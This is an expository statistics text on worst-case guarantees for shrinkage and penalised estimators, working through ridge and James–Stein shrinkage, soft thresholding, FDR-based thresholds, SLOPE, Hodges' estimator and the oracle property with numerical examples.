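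Setting the limit too high wastes data but keeps the guarantee. When the actual value is 4, a limit of 40 more than doubles the risk, but the risk stays below 10. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the risk grows in proportion to ‖θ‖² with no ceiling.

Even if the limit M is too small, the penalty still beats no penalty as long as ‖θ‖² is below 10 + 2M. With a limit of 10, for example, the penalty helps until ‖θ‖² reaches 30, three times the limit. It is usually safer to err on the large side, because the harm from too large a limit is capped, while the harm from too small a limit isn't.

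### Deciding whom to treat

Ishihara and Kurisu (2024), in *Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice*, studied wrong bounds in a problem that ends in a decision. An experiment provides a noisy estimate of a treatment's effect in each of several groups, and a planner must decide which groups to treat. One rule treats every group whose own estimate is positive. The pooling rule looks only at the sign of the average estimate and treats everyone or no one. Ishihara and Kurisu's shrinkage rule treats a group if

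w × (its own estimate) + (1 − w) × (the average estimate)

is at least zero. The bound, κ, is the furthest that any group's true effect may lie from the average effect. Regret here is the welfare that the planner loses by treating the wrong groups.

Finding the w with the smallest worst-case regret is hard when there are many groups, so they minimise an upper limit on that regret, which requires only a one-dimensional search for each group. For ten schools of equal size with noise variance 1, their formula gives w = 0.25 when κ is 0.25 and w = 0.66 when κ is 0.5. The upper limits on regret are:

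| Rule | Actual κ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling (w = 0) | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Shrinkage set for κ = 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Shrinkage set for κ = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Own estimates only (w = 1) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Ishihara and Kurisu conclude that the shrinkage rule is robust to a misspecified bound. In this example that is true of moderate errors. A planner who sets κ at half its actual value of 0.5 ends up at 0.19, only slightly above the 0.17 from ignoring the other schools. If κ is too small by a factor of four, the limit is more than twice 0.17, and it keeps rising as the effects spread further apart. (These are upper limits, so the actual worst-case regrets may be lower.)

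### Sensitive tuning with absolute values

Small errors in the bound can do far more harm with absolute-value methods. Berk, Plan and Yilmaz (2018, *Sensitivity of ℓ1 minimization to parameter choice*) compared three ways of using the sum of absolute values to estimate a sparse vector from direct noisy measurements. The statistician can minimise the misfit with the sum added as a penalty, minimise the misfit with a cap on the sum, or minimise the sum with a cap on the misfit. For any single data set, suitable settings make all three give the same answer. But the matching settings depend on the noise, so a safe setting in one version needn't correspond to a safe setting in another.

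The version with a cap on the sum is very sensitive to the choice of cap when there is little noise. Suppose that ten of a thousand schools have an effect of exactly 1, the rest have none, and the noise standard deviation σ is 0.00001. With the right cap, which is 10, the risk is at most about 61σ². With a cap of 9.99, the estimates of the ten effects have to fall short by 0.001 each, or a hundred noise standard deviations, and the risk is about 100,000σ². A cap of 10.01 is too loose to have any effect, so the risk is 1000σ², the same as for the raw measurements. Berk and colleagues proved that, as the noise goes to zero and the number of unknowns grows, the ratio of the risk with any other cap to the risk with the right one becomes infinite. They also report a case in which underestimating a tuning value by 50 per cent multiplied the error by a billion.

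The penalised version is much less sensitive to how its parameter is set. They prove that as the number of unknowns n grows, thresholds below √(2 log n) become infinitely worse than the optimum, whereas a threshold of μ√(2 log n), with μ above 1, is worse by at most a factor of order μ². This suggests erring towards a strong penalty. With a thousand means and ten non-zero effects, however, the asymmetry hasn't yet appeared. The best soft threshold is 1.95, with a worst-case risk of 61. Halving the threshold raises the risk to 177, and doubling it raises the risk to 162.

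For very sparse vectors, a cap on the misfit performs poorly even at its best setting, because the cap is fixed while the squared length of the noise varies from sample to sample by more than the entire risk of a good estimator.

### A ridge rule that estimates its own strength

Adaptation means choosing an estimator that does nearly as well as if the bound were known, whatever the bound is. The James–Stein estimator does this for the quadratic penalty.

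Someone who knew ‖θ‖² for the ten schools would multiply the measurements by 1 − 10/(‖θ‖² + 10). The denominator is the expected value of ‖x‖², which the statistician can observe. The James–Stein estimator puts ‖x‖² in its place and changes the numerator from 10 to 8:

(1 − 8/‖x‖²)x.

This is ridge regression with an estimated strength of 8/(‖x‖² − 8). If ‖x‖² is 20, the shrinkage factor is 0.6 and the strength is 0.67. If ‖x‖² is below 8, the factor is negative, and setting it to zero always lowers the risk.

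To see where the 8 comes from, replace it with any number a and expand the squared error. The noise contributes 10, the squared correction contributes a² times the average of 1/‖x‖², and the cross term contributes −2a times the average of z·x/‖x‖², where z is the noise. Integration by parts turns this last average into 8 times the average of 1/‖x‖². With E for the average, the risk is

10 − (16a − a²)E(1/‖x‖²),

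which is smallest at a = 8. Johnstone shows that E(1/‖x‖²) is at least 1/(8 + ‖θ‖²), so the risk at a = 8 is at most

10 − 64/(8 + ‖θ‖²).

The oracle in the next table is the best fixed strength for the actual ‖θ‖²:

| Estimator | ‖θ‖² = 0 | 10 | 40 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9.90 |
| James–Stein (upper limit) | 2 | 6.4 | 8.7 | 9.94 |
| Strength 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 252.5 |
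| No penalty | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The James–Stein risk is never more than 2 above the oracle's, even though the data give only a rough estimate of ‖θ‖². This is because the risk changes slowly near the best strength, so even a poor estimate of the strength increases the risk only slightly.

The estimator's risk is below 10 for every vector but approaches 10 as ‖θ‖² grows, so its worst case is 10. No estimator has a lower worst case, so this one is minimax over all vectors.

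With d means, the 16a in the risk formula becomes 2a(d − 2). For one or two means this is zero or negative, so there is nothing to gain, and E(1/‖x‖²) is also infinite. No other estimator dominates the raw measurements in those cases either. With three or more means there is always a gain.

The guarantee applies to the total risk over all the schools. Suppose one school has an effect of 6.3 and the other nine have none, so that ‖θ‖² is about 40. The total risk falls from 10 to about 8.6 because the estimates for the nine schools improve, but the risk for the one school where the programme works rises from 1 to about 2.3.

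James–Stein shrinkage can also remove the need to know the ellipsoid in Pinsker's theorem. Johnstone describes an estimator that groups a function's wavelet coefficients by scale and applies the James–Stein rule to each group. The risk in each group exceeds its oracle's by at most two noise variances, and there are few groups. As the noise shrinks, the estimator reaches the minimax risk, including the constant, over a whole family of ellipsoids of different smoothness and size, without knowing which one contains the true function. However, Abramovich, Benjamini and colleagues (2005), in *Adapting to Unknown Sparsity by controlling the False Discovery Rate*, note that James–Stein shrinkage has the same poor convergence rates as linear estimators on sparse classes.

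### Combining two estimates of one number

James–Stein shrinkage does not help someone who needs only a single number. For that problem, *Adapting to Misspecification* (Armstrong, Kline and Sun, 2024) starts from two estimates, one precise but possibly biased and the other unbiased but noisier.

Their main example is the effect of an additional newspaper on turnout in US presidential elections from 1868 to 1928. A standard regression estimates that each extra newspaper raised turnout by 0.26 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. This restricted estimate may be biased if the effect differed between places and periods. An unrestricted estimate allows for such differences and gives 0.43, with a standard error of 0.14.

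The difference between the estimates, −0.17, is itself a noisy estimate of the restricted estimate's bias b. If the restricted estimate is the most precise one available when b is zero, which is nearly true here, the difference has a standard error of

√(0.14² − 0.09²) = 0.107.

Dividing it by 0.107 gives a single observation of the scaled bias with noise variance 1. If the researcher also knew a bound on |b|, the problem would be to estimate one mean in a known interval, and the minimax estimate of the bias would lead to the minimax estimate of the newspaper effect.

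When the bound is unknown, Armstrong and colleagues compare each estimator with an oracle, the minimax estimator for the true bound. For each bound B, they divide the estimator's worst-case risk over |b| ≤ B by the minimax risk for that B. They call this ratio the adaptation regret and seek the estimator that minimises its largest value over all B. A ratio of 1.44 means that the estimator's worst-case risk is 44 per cent above the oracle's.

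They show that this is an ordinary minimax problem with a different loss, the squared error divided by the oracle's risk at the actual bias. A computer can solve it by searching for the least favourable prior, which puts its weight on separate points. The solution has no simple formula, but soft thresholding the estimated bias does almost as well. If V is the variance of the restricted estimate divided by that of the unrestricted one, the best threshold is close to

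0.45 − 0.24 log V.

Here V is 0.41, for which the formula gives 0.66 and the exact value is 0.64.

To apply the rule, multiply 0.64 by 0.107 to get a threshold of 0.069. The estimated bias shrinks from −0.17 to −0.10, and subtracting this from 0.26 gives

0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36.

The optimal estimator also gives 0.36. Pre-testing, a common practice, uses the unrestricted estimate only if the two estimates differ significantly. Here they differ by about 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual 1.96, so a pre-test selects 0.26 and ignores the indication of bias.

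| Estimator | Estimate | Greatest excess over the oracle | Greatest excess over the unrestricted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.43 | 145% | 0% |
| Restricted | 0.26 | infinite | infinite |
| Pre-test | 0.26 | 134% | 87% |
| Optimally adaptive | 0.36 | 44% | 39% |
| Soft threshold | 0.36 | 46% | 25% |

*Adapting to Misspecification* gives the pre-test's greatest excess over the oracle as 118 per cent in its introduction but 134 per cent in its results table. Recalculating the figure from the risk formula supports the table. On either figure, pre-testing is much worse than the adaptive rules. Its risk is highest when the bias is about two standard errors, which is large enough to do damage but is missed by the test about half the time. Armstrong and colleagues prefer the soft threshold to the optimum because it is two percentage points worse on the first measure but fourteen better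 on the second.

The method adapts the estimate but can't adapt a confidence interval. Any interval that is valid for every possible bias must be about as long as the usual interval around the unrestricted estimate, even when the bias is zero. An interval extending 1.96 × 0.14 on either side of the soft-threshold estimate runs from 0.09 to 0.64, and its coverage is between 93 and 98 per cent, depending on the bias. The interval computed after a pre-test can have coverage as low as 67 per cent.

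Adaptation works less well when the restricted estimate is far more precise than the unrestricted one. If its variance is a hundredth of the unrestricted variance, the formula gives a threshold of 1.56. The soft-threshold rule then has about 4.9 times the oracle's risk when there is no bias, and 3.4 times the unrestricted risk when the bias is large. For such cases, Armstrong and colleagues suggest limiting the worst-case risk to, say, 50 per cent above the unrestricted risk, and adapting as well as possible within that limit. If even this is unattractive, researchers have to argue about how large the bias is.

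### When the number of non-zero effects is unknown

For sparse vectors, the unknown bound is k, the number of non-zero effects. Abramovich and colleagues give an example of how a wrong guess at k can increase the error. In a simulated data set of 10,000 means with noise variance 1, ten means were 5.21 and the rest were zero. A hard threshold of 3.72, suited to ten effects, had a squared error of 38.8. A threshold of 3.03, suited to a hundred effects, let through many more noise values and had a squared error of 221.1.

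Their remedy sets the threshold by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of the non-zero estimates whose true effect is zero. The user chooses a target q for this rate, and the procedure with n measurements is to:

1. Sort the measurements by absolute size, largest first.
2. Compare the kth largest with a cutoff tₖ, the value that pure noise exceeds in absolute size with probability qk/n.
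3. Find the last k at which the measurement reaches its cutoff, and use that cutoff as a hard threshold for all the measurements.

For a thousand measurements and q = 0.05, the cutoff is 4.06 for the largest measurement, 3.48 for the tenth and 2.81 for the hundredth. The threshold therefore falls when many measurements are large. In the example with 10,000 means, the procedure set a threshold of 4.02 and kept twelve measurements, two of them false. When a hundred of the means were 4.52, it set a threshold of 3.54 and kept 84, five of them false.

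Abramovich and colleagues proved that if q converges to a limit of at most ½ and doesn't fall faster than 1/log n, the procedure's worst-case risk divided by the minimax risk tends to 1. This holds for a wide range of k at once, and also for ℓp balls with small p. If q is above ½, the ratio for k-sparse vectors tends to 1 + (2q − 1)/(1 − q), which is 3 at q = 0.75. So a minimax estimate roughly requires that at least half the discoveries be real.

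The theorem requires k to be at least (log n)⁵ and to be a vanishing fraction of n. With a thousand means, (log n)⁵ is about 15,700, so k would have to exceed the number of means. The theorem therefore applies only to extremely large problems and doesn't show that the procedure is close to minimax for the thousand schools.

SLOPE turns the same cutoffs into a convex penalty. It multiplies the largest absolute coefficient by t₁, the second largest by t₂ and so on, and sums the products, whereas the lasso gives every coefficient the same weight. When the columns of X are uncorrelated and of unit length, Bogdan and co-workers proved that SLOPE keeps the false discovery rate at or below q in samples of any size. Su and Candès later proved a minimax result for regressions with independent Gaussian predictors. With d coefficients and n observations, if k/d and k(log d)/n both tend to zero, then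 for any k-sparse truth the squared error is at most slightly above 2σ²k log(d/k), with probability tending to 1. No estimator can improve on this worst-case limit, and SLOPE reaches it without needing k as an input.

As with soft thresholding, the limit is a poor guide to smaller problems. For ten very large, well-separated effects among a thousand means, SLOPE with q = 0.05 shrinks each effect by its own cutoff and has a risk of about 146. That is almost the same as soft thresholding's worst case at √(2 log n), a threshold that also doesn't use k, and more than twice soft thresholding's worst case at the best threshold for ten effects.

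### Letting the data choose the strength

In practice most people choose the strength by estimating the risk of each candidate and taking the lowest estimate. When the noise is Gaussian with known variance, Stein's unbiased risk estimate does this without held-out data. For the ten schools and a shrinkage factor c, it is

(1 − c)²‖x‖² + 20c − 10.

For any fixed c, the risk estimate averages exactly to the true risk, whatever the true effects are. But if the statistician chooses the c with the lowest estimate, that estimate understates the risk of the resulting rule on average. The chosen c is 1 − 10/‖x‖², and its estimated risk is 10 − 100/‖x‖². If all the effects are zero, the estimated risk averages −2.5, but the rule's actual risk is 2.5.

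The rule is nevertheless a good one. It is the James–Stein rule with a = 10 instead of 8, so its risk is 10 − 60E(1/‖x‖²), which is below the raw measurements' risk of 10 at every truth. With d means, the same argument works whenever d is at least 5. With three means, the tuned rule does worse than the raw measurements when the effects are large. An unbiased risk estimate therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that tuning helps, and the risk of the tuned rule has to be calculated separately.

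Such calculations aren't always available. Abramovich and colleagues note that choosing a threshold by the unbiased risk estimate adapts well over moderately sparse classes, but that there is a major technical barrier to proving this for very sparse ones. Simulations have also shown that the method is unstable for those classes.

Cross-validation doesn't require the noise variance to be known. For a fixed strength, the held-out error is an unbiased estimate of the prediction error of a fit to the smaller training sample. This estimate has the same weakness once it is used to select the strength, and the selected strength can be very noisy. Suppose each of the ten schools has two measurements, u and v, each with noise variance 2, so their average has variance 1. If the statistician fits on u and tests on v, the factor with the lowest held-out error is u·v/‖u‖². When ‖θ‖² is 10, the numerator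 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 9.

Neither method accounts for truths other than the one that generated the data. A low cross-validation error is evidence about performance in this problem, but it does not limit the risk elsewhere in the class. A worst-case guarantee for a cross-validated penalty would require treating the selection step as part of the estimator and finding the largest risk of the whole procedure over the class.

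### A fixed strength in the middle

If tuning is noisy, a fixed compromise may do as well as a tuned strength. *Covariance-Calibrated Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Bai and Zhu, October 2026) gives a simple case where the compromise is the minimax-regret choice. Suppose the excess risk of strength λ is B(λ − ζ)², where B is known and the best strength ζ could be anywhere between l and u. The worst ζ is whichever end of the interval is further from λ, so the best choice is the midpoint, with a largest regret of B(u − l)²/4. Choosing either end would quadruple the largest regret.

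Chen and colleagues' own application is prediction-powered inference, which estimates regression coefficients from a small number of measured outcomes and many machine predictions. The strength, which ranges from 0 to 1 and defaults to ½, controls an adjustment to the weight on one part of the fitting criterion. In eight simulated settings, the best fixed strength, which they found by using the true coefficients, gave a risk only 1.30 to 2.57 per cent lower than the default did. Choosing the strength by an unbiased risk estimate with known noise variance gave a lower average risk than the default in four settings and a higher one in the other four, but the differences were small compared with the simulation error.

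They also analysed a compromise that penalises the chosen strength by τ for each unit it departs from ½. Its risk exceeds the default's by at most V/(4τ), where V measures how erratically the error in the risk estimate changes with the strength. A large τ therefore limits how much tuning can raise the risk, but it also prevents most of the improvement.

This evidence concerns one estimator whose risk changes little with its strength, and the midpoint rule doesn't carry over directly to ridge regression. For the ten schools, the excess risk of a shrinkage factor c is (10 + ‖θ‖²)(c − c*)², where c* is the best factor for the actual truth. The multiplier grows with ‖θ‖², so the same error in c adds more risk when the effects are large. If ‖θ‖² is at most 40, the best factor lies between 0 and 0.8. The largest regret is 8 at the midpoint, 0.4, but only about 3.1 at a factor of 0.55.

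The James–Stein estimator has a largest regret of 2 by the same measure, without using the limit. If the limit is 10 instead of 40, the best fixed factor has a largest regret of 0.86. The two methods have the same largest regret when the limit is about 23. For ten means, a limit on ‖θ‖² is therefore worth using in this way only if the statistician can confidently set it below about twice the total noise variance.

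## Stating a worst-case guarantee and checking it

Statisticians often describe soft thresholding as minimax for sparse vectors. Nobody could check that claim as it stands, because it leaves out most of what it depends on. A version that someone could check is longer:

Suppose a statistician measures each of n unknown means once, with independent Gaussian noise of known variance σ², and knows that at most k of the means are non-zero. The worst-case expected total squared error of soft thresholding at σ√(2 log(n/k)), divided by the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve, tends to 1 as n grows and k/n shrinks to zero.

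### The parts of a guarantee

The longer version has six parts, and changing any of them can change the conclusion:

| Part | In this claim | What a different choice can do |
|---|---|---|
| Class | At most k non-zero means, of any size | If ten effects in a thousand all equal 1, the best quadratic penalty has a risk of 10 and a soft threshold of 1.95 has 22 |
| Loss | Total squared error | For a proportion, dividing the squared error by p(1 − p) removes the penalty altogether |
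| Rivals | All estimators | Among linear estimators, no penalty is minimax, with a risk of 1000 for a thousand means |
| Precision | A ratio that tends to 1 | For ten effects in a thousand, this threshold has a worst case of 102, and 1.95 has 61 |
| Average or probability | Expected loss | A bound with 95 per cent probability puts no limit on the other 5 per cent |
| Known in advance | σ², k and the form of the noise | Without k, the threshold √(2 log n) has a worst case of 148 |

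Writers most often leave out the class of estimators being compared. Johnstone labels every minimax risk to show whether that class is all estimators, linear ones or threshold rules, and this is a good habit to copy.

Average and high-probability guarantees are hard to convert into each other. The raw measurements of the ten schools have an expected loss of 10, and their loss is below 18.3 in 95 per cent of data sets. The expected loss alone guarantees only that the loss is below 200 in 95 per cent of data sets. In the other direction, a rule that loses 5 in 99 per cent of data sets and 10,000 in the rest satisfies a 99 per cent bound of 5, but its expected loss is about 105.

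### Guarantees at one truth and over the whole class

Many theorems give pointwise guarantees, which describe what happens as the sample grows while the truth stays fixed. The sample size needed can differ for each truth, and there may be no size large enough for all of them. Limiting the worst case requires a uniform guarantee, in which one sample size works for every truth in the class.

The econometrician Joel Horowitz explains the difference in *The ET Interview* (2024) using a mean known to be at least zero. Suppose the true mean is 0.1, the noise variance is 1, and the statistician replaces any negative sample mean with zero. With 25 observations, the estimate is exactly zero 31 per cent of the time, so its distribution is far from a bell curve. With 10,000 observations, this practically never happens. But if the true mean is 0.005, the estimate is zero 31 per cent of the time even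 with 10,000 observations. For any sample size, some positive mean is small enough to make the estimate zero this often.

Joseph Hodges devised the standard example of how pointwise results can mislead, and Lucien Le Cam published it in 1953. Given n observations with noise variance 1, Hodges' estimator is the sample mean if its absolute value exceeds n^(−1/4), and zero otherwise. This is hard thresholding, with a penalty of 1/√n on every non-zero estimate. The next table gives its scaled risk, which is n times the expected squared error. The sample mean's scaled risk is always 1.

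| True mean | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.11 | 9.0 | 853 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 50.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Worst case | 5.6 | 68.9 | 858 | infinite |

For every fixed mean, Hodges' estimator ends up at least as good as the sample mean, and it is far better at zero. Its worst case meanwhile grows roughly like √n. With 10,000 observations, the worst true mean is about 0.088. That is almost nine standard errors from zero, so nobody looking at the data would doubt that it was positive, yet the estimate is zero about 88 per cent of the time. The bad region moves towards zero as n grows, which is why it never shows up in a limit taken at a fixed truth. (The unscaled worst case does fall, from 0.056 to 0.0009 across the table, but the risk of the sample mean falls from 0.01 to 0.000001.)

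### The oracle property

Some popular penalties behave like Hodges' estimator. One is SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation), which Jianqing Fan and Runze Li introduced in 2001. It pulls small estimates towards zero as the lasso does, pulls larger ones less, and leaves very large ones alone. With suitable tuning it has what Fan and Li called the oracle property. *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* (Wu and Zhou, 2016) defines this to mean that the probability that the estimator sets all the truly zero coefficients to zero tends to 1, and that its estimates of the others have the same limiting distribution they would have if the statistician had known which were zero. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) describes stronger results, in which the SCAD estimate equals the oracle's estimate with probability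 tending to 1.

All of this is pointwise, meaning that it holds for each fixed value of the coefficients. In *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, Leeb and Pötscher (2007) proved that in a regression with a fixed number of coefficients, any estimator that sets the truly zero coefficients to zero with probability tending to 1 has a worst-case scaled risk that grows without limit as the sample size increases. The worst-case scaled risk of least squares stays bounded.

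Their proof starts with the case where all the true coefficients are zero, so that the estimate is zero with probability tending to 1. It then shifts the true coefficients to s/√n, for some fixed vector s. This shift is of the same order as the noise in the estimates, so any event whose probability tends to 0 before the shift also has probability tending to 0 after it. The estimate is therefore still zero with probability tending to 1, and its scaled squared error is then ‖s‖². Since s can be arbitrarily long, the worst-case scaled error is unbounded.

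The same trade-off holds for a single Gaussian mean at any sample size. Suppose an estimator gives a non-zero answer in only one sample in 10,000 when the true mean is zero. The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the most powerful test for a given rate of false alarms. It implies that when the true mean is three standard errors from zero, the estimate is zero at least 76 per cent of the time, so the scaled risk is at least 6.9. If the false-alarm rate is one in a million, the scaled risk at four standard errors is at least 12.4.

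Leeb and Pötscher showed that near any coefficient vector with at least one zero there are true coefficient vectors on which these penalties perform badly, and that these vectors can be sparse themselves. This is awkward because the penalties are meant for sparse vectors.

Fan and Li simulated SCAD at a single coefficient vector, (3, 1.5, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0). Leeb and Pötscher repeated the simulation but moved five of the coefficients by γ/√n, for 101 values of γ between 0 and 8. At γ = 0, SCAD beat least squares comfortably. At the worst γ, SCAD's error was about twice that of least squares when there were n = 60 observations, and about three times when n = 960. Wu and Zhou sensibly conclude that simulations can support either side of this argument, depending on which coefficients are chosen.

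The worst case grows with more data because the penalty is tuned to find every zero. When Leeb and Pötscher used Fan and Li's original range of penalty strengths, which doesn't meet the conditions for the oracle property, the worst case was still about twice that of least squares but didn't grow with more data. Similarly, a hard threshold fixed at 1.96 standard errors has a worst-case scaled risk of about 2.5 at every sample size, but it gives 5 per cent of true zeros a non-zero estimate, however large the sample.

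The oracle property is also easy to obtain. Wu and Zhou show this by building it into modified versions of ordinary estimators. Multiplying Hodges' threshold by a thousand, for example, leaves all the limits in the table unchanged. With 10,000 observations, the threshold becomes 100, and the estimator estimates a true mean of 50 as zero.

### Uniform over what?

A result described as "uniform" may not be a worst-case guarantee over the true coefficients, because it can be uniform over something else. *The Lambert Penalty* (Yüzbaşı, 2026) proposes a penalty that sets scores below λ to zero, shrinks those between λ and about 2.7λ, and leaves larger ones alone. The abstract describes its estimates as "uniformly equivalent to the oracle estimator over an asymptotic tuning band". This result is uniform over the penalty strengths in the band, while the true coefficients stay fixed.

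The penalty strength n^(−1/4) lies in this band. With 10,000 observations and noise variance 1, it equals 0.1. A coefficient of 0.05 is then five standard errors from zero, but the penalty almost always removes it, which gives a scaled risk of 25. With a million observations, a coefficient half the penalty strength has a scaled risk of 250. The worst-case scaled risk therefore grows without bound as n increases, even though the theorem is correct.

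Yüzbaşı acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover signals that shrink as the sample grows, or an increasing number of coefficients, and that nobody has proved that ordinary cross-validation selects a penalty strength within the band. In the simulations, the Lambert penalty had the lowest prediction error in six of eight settings with strong, equal signals, but the lasso had the lowest error in ten of the sixteen settings with the weakest signals.

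### The defence of such penalties

*Model Selection Techniques* (2018) accepts the criticism about worst-case risk but still finds it interesting that a penalty can achieve the oracle property in a single stage of regression. This is a fair point about variable selection, because someone who wants to know which variables belong in a model has a different loss from someone who wants accurate coefficients, and may not care much about the worst-case squared error.

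Horowitz offers a defence based on squared error. A data set on wages may contain hundreds of variables, such as whether someone speaks an obscure foreign language, whose effects are tiny but not zero. Leaving them out slightly biases the estimated return to education but may reduce its variance a lot. Horowitz and Huang (2013), in *Penalized Estimation of High-Dimensional Models Under a Generalized Sparsity Condition*, gave conditions under which several penalties separate the large coefficients from the small ones with probability approaching 1, and so estimate the large ones more accurately.

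For instance, suppose two predictors each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, the noise variance is 1, and we want to estimate only the first coefficient. Least squares with both predictors has a scaled risk of 5.3. If we drop the second predictor, the scaled risk is 1 + 0.81h², where h is √n times the second coefficient. This is 1.8 when h is 1, but 21 when h is 5.

The defence therefore needs a gap between the large coefficients and the small ones. In Horowitz's example, the small ones are of order 1/√n, the large ones are of a greater order, and inference is possible only for the large ones. The defence changes the guarantee by excluding coefficients of intermediate size from the class and counting errors only in the large ones in the loss. The result is useful to someone who has reason to believe the gap exists. The data can't establish the gap, because coefficients that would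 fall in it are the hardest to classify.

### Oracle inequalities

Leeb and Pötscher warn against confusing the oracle property with an oracle inequality, which is a much stronger result. An oracle inequality bounds an estimator's risk by an oracle's risk at the same truth, for every truth and sample size. Luu, Fadili and Chesneau (2017) give a general form in *Sharp Oracle Inequalities for Low-complexity Priors*. Each candidate in a family has an error and a remainder that depends on the candidate's complexity, and the estimator's error is at most C times the smallest sum of the two. They call the inequality sharp when C is 1.

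Johnstone gives one for soft thresholding. The oracle knows which means are larger than the noise standard deviation σ, keeps those measurements and sets the rest to zero. Its risk is the sum of min(θᵢ², σ²). For every vector of n means, soft thresholding at σ√(2 log n) has a risk of at most

(2 log n + 1)(σ² + Σ min(θᵢ², σ²)).

With a thousand schools and at most ten effects, the oracle's risk is at most 10, so the bound is 14.8 × 11, or about 163. The actual worst case is 148.

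Turning this into a minimax statement takes two more steps, because the oracle isn't a real estimator. We first find the oracle's largest risk over the class. Then we use the earlier methods for proving optimality to find a lower bound on the worst-case risk of every real estimator over the same class.

In the ten schools example, if ‖θ‖² is at most 40, the oracle inequality for the James–Stein estimator limits its risk to 2 + (8 × 40)/(8 + 40), or 8.7. No estimator has a worst-case risk below 6.4 on this class, so the James–Stein worst case is at most about 35 per cent above the minimax risk. Johnstone takes the same steps for thresholded wavelets and finds that their worst-case risk is within a logarithmic factor of the minimax risk over a wide range of function classes at once.

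Without the second step, an oracle inequality can make a poor estimator look good, because the oracle may be only the best of an unsuitable set of estimators. If one school in a thousand has an effect of 10 and the rest have none, the James–Stein estimator's risk is within 2 of the best quadratic penalty's risk of 91, but soft thresholding at 1.95 has a risk of only 18.

### From an upper bound to exact minimaxity

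Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reviews methods for choosing policies from experimental data, where the loss is the welfare forgone by recommending the wrong policy. The exact worst case is often impossible to calculate in such problems, so researchers prove bounds. Opocher's classification of the results applies equally well to penalties:

| Result | What the proof must supply | Example |
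|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | A number U that the risk never exceeds in the class | 1 + t² for soft thresholding of one mean at t |
| Sharp upper bound | A truth at which the risk equals U | 5 for the ten schools at strength 1, when ‖θ‖² = 10 |
| Rate-optimal | An upper bound and a lower bound for all procedures that shrink at the same rate | Thresholded wavelets for functions of bounded variation, at n^(−2/3) |
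| Exactly minimax | A lower bound for all procedures that equals U | The constant-risk estimate of a proportion |

A sharp bound is the exact worst case of one procedure, but another procedure may have a lower worst case. For the ten schools the lower bound is 4.5, so strength 1 is exactly minimax only among linear estimators. When the upper and lower bounds don't meet, the usual fallback is rate-optimality, which can hide a large constant. Opocher uses "sharp" to mean that some truth reaches the bound, whereas in Luu and colleagues' oracle inequalities it means that the leading constant is 1.

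Sometimes the risk never reaches the bound but comes as close to it as we like. An estimator of one mean can be written as x + g(x), where x is the measurement and g is the correction. By Stein's identity, its risk is 1 plus the average of g² + 2g′. For soft thresholding with threshold t, g² + 2g′ equals t² beyond the threshold and x² − 2 within it, so the risk never exceeds 1 + t². As the true effect grows, nearly all measurements fall beyond the threshold and the risk approaches this bound. *Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (2026) uses the same argument for another shrinkage rule whose correction levels off at a constant.

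Bounds can also rank two procedures when neither worst case is known. If a lower bound on the first procedure's worst case is above an upper bound on the second's, the second has the smaller worst case. Opocher calls this minimax dominance. For the ten schools with ‖θ‖² at most 40, strength 9 has a risk of 32.5 at one truth in the class, and the James–Stein risk is at most 8.7 throughout the class, so James–Stein has the smaller worst case. Two upper bounds can't rank the procedures, because the one with the higher bound may have the smaller worst case. A procedure that is minimax dominant can still have higher risk at some truths. If the programme does nothing, strength 9 has a risk of 0.1 and the James–Stein estimator has about 2.

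Opocher adds two cautions. The guarantee is an average over samples that the researcher might have drawn, so it applies to the method and not to the particular recommendation it produces. Also, the true distribution that makes a bound sharp is often a degenerate one that would be implausible in practice or that the data may later rule out.

### Searching for the worst truth

When there is no formula for the worst case, a computer can search for it. Drawing truths at random from the class works badly, because the worst ones may occupy very little of it. For Hodges' estimator with a million observations, the scaled risk exceeds 10 on only about 3 per cent of the interval from −1 to 1. Twenty random draws miss that region about half the time, and averaging the results makes the problem even easier to miss.

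It is better to maximise the risk directly:

1. Use symmetry to reduce the search. The risk of a quadratic penalty with one strength depends only on ‖θ‖², so one dimension is enough.
2. Start an optimiser from many points, including the likely trouble spots: the edge of the class, effects just below a threshold, and vectors with a few equal entries.
3. Estimate the risk at the worst point again with fresh simulated data.
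4. Report the point, its risk and the simulation error, along with the region searched.

The third step matters because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. The raw measurements of the ten schools have a risk of 10 at every truth. If we estimated that risk at a thousand truths, with 500 separate data sets for each, the largest estimate would be about 10.6.

Even a thorough search gives only a lower bound on the worst case. If there is also a proved upper bound, the search can have underestimated the worst case by at most the difference between the two. For soft thresholding of one mean with a threshold of 1.95, the highest risk found is 4.3 when the search covers effects up to 3, and 4.7 when it extends to 4. The upper bound is 4.8, so the wider search underestimates the worst case by at most about 0.1.

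### An example with three regimes

Zhao (2026), in *Functional Autoregression Without Truncation*, compares ways of predicting a curve, such as a day's air pollution, from the previous day's curve. One method uses a quadratic penalty with a cross-validated strength. The others keep just enough principal components, the main patterns of variation, to explain a fixed share of the variance. Zhao simulated three regimes, in which the true relationship involved 3, 10 or 25 dimensions, and reported each method's highest average forecast error among them:

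| Method | Worst error, n = 100 | Worst error, n = 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty | 0.546 | 0.510 |
| Components explaining 80% of variance | 0.580 | about 0.52 |
| Components explaining 99% of variance | 0.775 | 0.530 |

Reporting the error in the worst regime is much more informative than averaging over all three. The penalty had the lowest error in its worst regime at every sample size. Its advantage over the 99 per cent rule is large, but its advantage over the 80 per cent rule is 6 per cent with 100 curves and roughly 2 per cent with 800.

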